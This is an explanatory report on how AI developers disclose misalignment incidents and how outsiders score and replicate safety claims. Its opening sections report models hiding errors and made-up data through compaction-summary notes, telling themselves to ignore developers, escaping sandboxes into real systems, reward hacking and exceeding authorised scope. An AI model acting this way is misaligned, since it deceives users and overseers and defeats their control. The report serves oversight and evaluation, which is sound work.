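When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, the model condenses its work so far into a "compaction summary" and continues from that. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used these summaries during training to pass on instructions for hiding errors. It disclosed this and five other cases on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A compaction summary normally goes to the same model continuing the same task, although some news reports described the instructions as messages to future versions of the model.

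Infobae's *OpenAI descubre que sus modelos de IA dejaban notas a sus sucesores* (2026) reports that one agent building a financial model could not find the historical data the user wanted. It proposed making up "reasonable" figures for 2024 and told its successor to disclose this only if the user asked, and otherwise to reply with just a link to the file. Another agent, compiling a directory of suppliers, noticed a possible mismatch between its sources and its labels and advised against mentioning it unless necessary. 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the successors apparently did not follow these instructions.

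OpenAI says it has fixed the specific problem. Press coverage of the disclosure gives no failure rate before or after the fix and mentions no outside confirmation. Confirmation would be difficult because, as Infobae points out, a model that can hide its misbehaviour may only appear to have stopped. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI told the news site Axios that the six incidents resulted from insufficient security controls and from models advancing faster than expected. These causes do not explain why Sol tried to conceal its errors.

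OpenAI discovered the notes on 9 July, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had already published an evaluation of Sol's final checkpoint on 26 June. If both dates are right, METR's evaluation cannot confirm the repair. Readers would also need to know whether OpenAI changed the finished model or only the training of later ones.

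OpenAI gave somewhat more evidence about the extent of a related fault. An unreleased model from the Astra family had written summaries containing instructions to ignore messages from developers. After its monitoring system detected this, OpenAI built a dedicated detector, scanned the training data and found 27 affected summaries. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* reports that OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare. The count is a useful starting point for judging a repair, but readers would need the total number of summaries to calculate a rate.

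OpenAI's new reporting framework should speed up such disclosures. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised the framework after outside researchers revealed that its agents had been posting on a disused wiki.

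Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, and technical staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six working days for cases that need little further investigation and 12 for those that need some. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. The Sol notes took almost ten weeks to reach the public.

The framework allows OpenAI to publish a report before it has fully corrected the behaviour. Outsiders could then measure the fault while it still exists, which gives them a baseline they usually lack. But the report cannot show that a later correction worked unless OpenAI updates it.

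### Pauses and a shelved release

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes several pauses in testing and training. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In response, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk training environments, which are practice tasks for reinforcement learning with software that scores the model's work.

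During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test, block them and alert a person. It also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests into better-isolated sandboxes. It searched records of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, although models had made use of various configuration mistakes. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk environments remained closed.

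The post also describes earlier corrections. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had no reviewer, and it exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned to do this and changed the training environments.

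Anthropic also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. Outsiders could not have observed these corrections. ChatGPT's users could compare GPT-4o before and after its rollback, but the public never had access to the discarded version of Mythos Preview.

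To test its explanation of the fault, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated security incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several released Anthropic models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause such behaviour. OpenAI offered no comparable evidence for GPT-4o.

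The experiment does not show how much flawed environments contributed to the real incidents, or compare models trained before and after the April repairs. Anthropic does not claim that flawed environments were the only cause. The repairs were incomplete because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR when it published the post. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that METR's review of OpenAI's incident was already public.

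A decision not to release a model gives outsiders even less to examine. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know what the tests were, how often the model failed and what result would allow a release. They cannot repeat the tests themselves because they have no access to the model. They also cannot tell from its absence from ChatGPT whether staff are still using it, which matters because the GitHub case shows that an internal model can affect people outside the company.

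### Comparing the accounts

| Fault | Stated cause | Stated repair | Before-and-after measurement | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | A combination of training changes, including a signal from user ratings | New system prompt, then rollback; changes to release tests | None published | Users could see the behaviour change |
| Claude gives worse answers, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure faults | Corrected routing, reversed changes, new tests | Share of requests misrouted during the fault | Users could see obvious errors stop |
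| Grok raises "white genocide", May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the system prompt | Published prompts, reviews, monitoring | None published | Anyone can read the published prompt |
| Grok posts antisemitic messages, July 2025 | Old instructions added by an update | Code removed, new prompt published | None published | Published prompt only |
| OpenAI's internal model evades controls, 2026 | Persistence; poor memory for instructions in long tasks | Pause, training, monitoring, new tests | Replays described without figures | None mentioned |
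| GPT-5.6 Sol writes notes to hide errors, 2026 | Weak controls and fast progress, given for all six cases | "Specific problem" fixed | None in press coverage | None in press coverage |
| Claude models enter real systems, 2026 | Poor containment, self-serving reasoning and recklessness, perhaps worsened by flawed training | Pauses, classifier, stronger isolation, repaired environments | Experiment on the suspected cause, not on the repair | METR review planned |
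| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope, 2026 | None reported | Release shelved | None reported | None reported |

Most of these accounts do not give failure rates from the same test before and after the correction. OpenAI came closer in its GPT-6 Astra system card, where it ran the honeypot test on both Sol and Astra. But Astra is a new model that differs from Sol in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one correction.

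### Keeping a record of flaws and repairs

Developers publish these accounts in a mix of blog posts, system cards and social media posts, so a customer who wants to know whether a fault has been repaired in the version she uses may have to search all of them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes a system card that the developer updates with each flaw and its repair. The idea comes from software security, where each publicly known vulnerability gets a CVE number for everyone to refer to it by.

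In a proposed "hazard-aware" system card, each safety flaw would have an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, made up of the abbreviation for "AI Safety Hazard", the year and a running number. The card would describe the system's parts, list known hazards and the safeguards against each, and record which flaws the developer had fixed in each version. Software would generate and sign much of the card when the developer builds the system. A customer's software could then read the card and refuse an update with an unresolved hazard.

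Sidhpurwala and colleagues use an imaginary health chatbot as an example. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the flaw ASH-2025-0142, adjusts a safety filter and instructs the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. The developer then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with an entry naming the flaw, the fix and the affected parts.

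Such an entry would make it much easier to see what the developer had changed and when. It would not show whether the repair worked, because the example doesn't record how often the trick succeeded before and after the repair, and its link to the full incident report is internal. The entry for version 1.2 states that a change made to speed up the chatbot affected no safety components. The GPT-4o update is a reason to test such claims, since OpenAI had also expected that change to be fairly subtle.

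Under the proposal, each developer would assign its own hazard numbers until a central body exists. The paper acknowledges that this could produce overlapping numbers and misinformation about flaws, and that a detailed record could help attackers. Developers would therefore publish the hazards and evaluation methods but share the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard only through trusted channels. Outsiders without access to those channels would have to devise their own attacks to check a repair.

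A record by version would also help readers compare system cards. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 system card that it compares the new models with the latest versions of older ones, so the older models' scores may differ from those published earlier. If an older model's score has improved, a reader would need a dated list of changes to tell whether a repair could explain the improvement.

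## Measuring how complete the published documents are

A reader of a single system card may not notice what the developer left out. Several research groups have therefore listed what developers should publish and scored companies against those lists. In December 2025, one group gave xAI 14 points out of 100 and another gave it about 80%. To interpret these scores, readers need to know which documents the graders read, what they looked for and how strictly they judged.

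### How a transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual project, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about whether a company has published a particular piece of information. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into building a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use. A company can sometimes earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used.

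The team then asked 23 companies to report on their main model as of May 2025, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the reports themselves from what the companies had published. They also had an AI agent search for the same information. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, and for an average of eight, it missed material that they had found. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found.

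Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. Some initial agreement was to be expected because most answers were "no". The average score at this stage was about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time, well below 89.4%.

Each company then had a week to respond to its draft score, and many continued the discussion by email or in meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The final scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into answering the researchers.

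Finally, the team added up the points, giving every indicator equal weight, so a developer earned as many points for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing risk test results.

### Results of the 2025 index

The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, and xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

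The results on testing and safeguards are more relevant to this report than the totals. Many companies published test results, but very few published enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

| What the company published | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
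| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Which outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Which safeguards it added in post-training | 8 |
| How well those safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safeguards | 0 |

Companies earned 32% of the available points for risks and 37% for safeguards built into the model. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% for risks and 80% for safeguards, while xAI earned no points for either. Anthropic's total score was only 46 and OpenAI's was 35. Each earned at most three of the 34 points for describing how it built its model, which lowered its total. OpenAI's total would therefore mislead someone interested mainly in safety testing.

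The 17-point fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also awarded points more strictly. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

Four companies new to the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, also lowered the average. All scored 32 or less. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Companies cooperated less, too. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not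 in 2025.

The evidence of a decline is stronger where a company stopped publishing something specific. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a loss of information regardless of any changes to the indicators.

### Why xAI received both 14 and 80

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) automates the whole process of scoring a model's public documentation. For each item on a list, software searches the web for the documentation, and three language models then decide by majority vote whether the item is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the best documented, scoring about 80%.

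Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while risks and model safeguards account for only ten of the 100 points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. This difference alone cannot explain xAI's higher score in the Atlas. xAI received no points for risks or safeguards in the index, so giving those subjects more weight would have lowered its total.

A more likely explanation is that the graders read different documents. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed xAI's November card for Grok 4.1, which covers refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous abilities at length. The Atlas gives these subjects a lot of weight. But Mamirov and colleagues do not list the models behind each company's score, so it is unclear how much of xAI's 80% comes from that card.

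The Atlas is also easier to score well on. It gives separate credit for describing a model's inputs, outputs and architecture, and for naming the developer and the release date. Wan and colleagues gave a single point for basic facts about a model, and only if the company published all of them. The Atlas leaves out many subjects on which xAI published little, such as the cost of training and the number of users.

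The language models may also have graded too generously. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scores, and Wan and colleagues found that their agent was sometimes misled by irrelevant text. Separating this effect from the others would require scoring the same Grok card by both methods.

Each number measures how much of a particular list a company's documents cover, as judged by a particular kind of grader, so both may be right. A company's score can rise from 14 to 80 because it published a better card, or because the list, the grader or the model changed.

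### Grading the safety frameworks

Graders of safety frameworks look for commitments instead of test results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. The team derived 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks, and assigns responsibility for these decisions.

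One or more researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed the scores. The researchers marked down phrases such as "we may consider" because a company can do nothing and still keep such a promise. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can look up the passage behind a score and decide whether they disagree with the score.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores a lot by copying one another. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost none had a process for discovering kinds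 of risk it had not already listed.

SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, and readers can examine the reasons for G42's score.

The grading also covers only what a framework contains, not how good the contents are. A company can score well for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The results go out of date, too. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

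### Grading companies as a whole

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, covers more than published documents. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

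Two areas deal with testing and disclosure. Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing, and rewards for finding flaws. Information Sharing covers topics such as published system prompts, incident reports, and voluntary commitments.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
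| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The three leading companies score higher for sharing information than for the testing that information describes. But the Information Sharing grade depends on more than disclosure. It also depends on whether a company answered the institute's survey, supports safety regulation, and endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could therefore disclose everything about its tests and still lose marks for its political positions.

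The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, so they could use their judgement about evidence that does not fit a checklist. Because of this discretion, and because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade as they can with SaferAI's scores. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It had not answered the survey, so the experts had only public evidence about it.

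### Published or true

| Graders | Material | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Published information about one main model per company | 46 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Public documentation of 50 models | About 80% | About 80% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks | 34% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence and a survey | C+ | F |

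All four projects can establish whether a company has published something, but not whether it is true. A convincingly described but invented refusal rate would earn the same transparency score as a real one. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does use outside groups' tests of how models behave, but those tests do not check the companies' accounts of their own testing.

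Low scores are also an unreliable guide to what a company does. A company may test its models carefully and write little about it, or promise a lot and do little. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without an independent audit. Outsiders can establish with some confidence that a document is missing, because anyone can look for it.

### Missing and late system cards

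In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most powerful model at the time, without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a technical report some weeks later. According to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*, critics found that the report had too little detail to assess the model's risks.

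That article also covers GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card even though it was better at programming than some other models available at the time. An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. Google could not easily have said the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's position is arguably consistent with the 2023 White House commitments, which exempted less powerful models, but it leaves the developer to decide which of its models need a card.

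xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, complained that there was no information about any safety tests, according to Futurism. Barak works for a competitor, but his complaint was easy to check. KnowTechie reported that xAI said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, although it had not released the results. Outsiders had no way to tell whether the tests were thorough, or what they had found.

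A late card is less useful than one published on time, even if the contents are identical, because customers and journalists make many of their judgements about a model in its first weeks. For this reason, Wan and colleagues gave the point for risk tests only to companies that published the results when they released the model.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published long system cards for their main models. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal website, also examines Meta's safety report for its Muse Spark model. The essay argues, however, that readers can follow only part of the path from a test result to the decision to release a model.

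xAI published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) on 7 April, with results on misuse, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. Three months later it launched Grok 4.5 without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. Forkast, the trade news site that published Park's article, later reported that another new xAI model also lacked one. If Forkast is right, a company's good card for one model is a poor guide to what it will publish with the next.

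### Tracking changes to published policies

A company can also edit or replace a policy after publishing it. To catch unannounced changes, a tracker saves the page at regular intervals and uses software to compare each copy with the previous one. The comparison shows which words changed and between which dates, but not why. Companies could explain their reasons in a change log, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some corrections to their system cards.

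Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Someone who read only the current policies would not know that the earlier promises had been stronger.

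xAI published an eight-page draft safety framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline for the final version. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*). xAI released Grok 4 in July and the final framework in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version did not, and Grok 4 had exceeded those for cybersecurity. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but outsiders could raise the question only because they had a copy of the draft.

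## Repeating published tests from outside the company

Anyone with black-box access to a model can test whether some of the claims in its developer's documents are true, which scoring the documents cannot show. An outsider obtains the developer's test or builds a similar one, runs it on the public model and compares the result with the published figure. If the two disagree, the outsider has to find out whether the claim is wrong or the tests differed.

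Few published results have had this kind of check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight of the reports include any evaluation by a third party, and 22 copy some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports. Organisations that test the same model often get different results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for.

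### Making two tests comparable

| What must match | A mismatch that could change the result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The developer tested in English, the outsider in several languages |
| Model version | The developer tested a checkpoint and then trained it further |
| Harness | Only the developer's harness let the model run code |
| Attempts | The developer counted the best of five attempts, the outsider the first |
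| Grader | The developer counted a partial answer as a refusal, the outsider as a violation |
| Safeguards | A filter was off during the developer's test but on in the public product |

Developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to match all six. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting format, would have developers list the languages they tested and state whether a test used images as well as text. In the databases that Reuel and colleagues studied, 93.9% of results omitted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, and all results from tests of agents omitted the limits on each run.

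Two careful people could rebuild the same published test differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, distinguishes a test's documentation from how its released software behaves. Where these were incomplete or inconsistent, the auditors had to choose a setting themselves. If a language model grades the answers, people repeating the test would also need to give it the same instructions and treat disputed answers the same way, as *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) points out.

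Results also vary from run to run. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares the safety scores from smaller sets of runs with the score from ten runs. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because the smaller sets came from the same ten runs. Still, an outsider who ran such a test once could easily report a gap of several points where none exists.

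The chips that run a model can also affect its scores. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) predicted that scores computed on two graphics processors would agree to within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases. They did so in only 37 to 41%, although differences in individual cases may partly cancel out in an average.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports that its model breaks the rules on 0.5% of harmful requests. An outsider sends 1,000 comparable requests and finds 12 violations, or 1.2%. If the true rate were 0.5%, she would expect about five. The probability of exactly *k* violations in *n* independent requests, each with probability *p*, is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests from *n*. With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.005, the probabilities of 12 or more violations add up to about 0.5%, or 1 in 200, so luck is an unlikely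 explanation.

This calculation treats the developer's figure as exact. If the developer had also sent only 1,000 requests and found five violations, the evidence would be much weaker. Together, the two tests would have found 17 violations. If the true rate were the same in both, the outsider's test would include at least 12 of the 17 about 7% of the time.

The developer's claim could be true even if luck had nothing to do with the gap. Suppose the model breaks the rules in 0.2% of single questions and 2.2% of long conversations, and the two testers used different mixes:

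| | Developer's test | Outsider's test |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 17 violations in 8,500 | 1 violation in 500 |
| Long conversations | 33 violations in 1,500 | 11 violations in 500 |
| All requests | 50 in 10,000 (0.5%) | 12 in 1,000 (1.2%) |

The testers agree on the rate for each kind of request. If the developer publishes its mix of requests, the outsider can weight her own results to match it (85% of 0.2% plus 15% of 2.2% is 0.5%). If it publishes only the total, she cannot tell whether its claim is false. Her result is still useful to a customer whose users have long conversations, because that customer should expect a rate well above 0.5%.

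### When the public gets a different version

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, tested the released o3 and measured about 10% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). It published its results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*, 2025).

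The problems may have differed, since Epoch used a newer set of 290 and an earlier edition had 180. The model had certainly changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, had tested o3 before its release and said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use. In its own tests, ARC Prize found that the released version did much worse than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

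The same drop appeared on two unrelated tests, so the change of model probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's 25% may have been accurate for the model it tested, but customers could not use that model and most outsiders could not check the figure.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch conceded that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. However, it was free to publish its own results, and it published an o3 score that was unflattering to its funder.

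Meta's Llama 4 raised a similar problem in spring 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and these votes determine each model's rating. According to *Nobody's Perfect*, Meta admitted promoting scores from a version that developers could not use. The company denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

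Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies test many variants and publish only the score they preferred. This favours those companies even if their variants are equally good, because each rating depends partly on luck and the best of several is likely to be a lucky one.

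To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With margins of that size, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's variants presumably also differed in quality, which would have widened the range of scores it could choose from.

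Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models on the site. They disclose this, and the team's experiment with identical copies does not depend on their view of Meta. The team recommends that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

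With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra had to select what to carry forward in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features for long tasks to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it became too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
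| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both use maximum effort. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's tools. Both scores are legitimate if readers know which setup produced each.

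Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake in its own coverage. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation does not mention that this result came from the Provider Adapter.

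OpenAI also changed some scores after first publishing the page on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and later rose to 83%. Other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the scores to give its best estimates.

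A few points of variation would not explain a fall of almost ten points. An outsider checking one of these scores would need to know which copy of the page it came from. They would also need to know the effort setting, because OpenAI reports the highest score at any setting. For the hallucination test, they would need the questions as well. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card does not even give the number of questions.

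### Repeating a faulty test

Outsiders can reproduce a test's results even when the test itself is unreliable. SWE-bench Pro gives a model real programming tasks and checks its code with automatic tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for an older test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it had reproduced OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own programming agent. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reported those scores correctly.

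OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which software flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the software hadn't flagged.

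Some of the broken tasks rejected correct code for not following details that the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete code. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the smaller count, 200 tasks were broken and 531 were not, so the best models must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these passes may be due to lenient tests and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories.

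The tasks were public, so outsiders could audit them too. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one contributor said they had checked the whole set and found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is broadly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The contributor had reported the problem to the test's maintainers and received no reply.

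A scoring rule can mislead even when every task is sound. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. Repeating the test would confirm the scores without revealing this problem.

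### Repeating safety tests

The disputes over o3, Llama 4 and Astra were mostly about ability. Wan and colleagues found that companies seldom publish the code and prompts for the safety tests in their system cards, which makes those tests harder to repeat. Researchers can instead run public safety tests on the same models under different conditions.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) repeats published tests with several harnesses. One, called map-reduce, splits a task into parts, has the model work on each part separately and then combines the results. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the share of safe answers was between 1 and 38 percentage points lower with this harness than with plain questions, depending on the model. Some of the decline may come from information lost when the harness splits the question, rather than from the model becoming less willing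 to tell the truth. Either way, a developer's score for plain questions could be a poor guide for a customer who uses such a harness.

The study proposes that model cards include a table of safety scores, with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each way of using the model. An outsider could then repeat the test under the conditions closest to her own. Developers have rarely promised to arrange such repetitions themselves. Stelling and colleagues gave one safety framework 10% on the criterion of arranging them, because it mentioned possible outside evaluators but not that they would repeat the company's tests.

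### Secret questions, cost and blocked accounts

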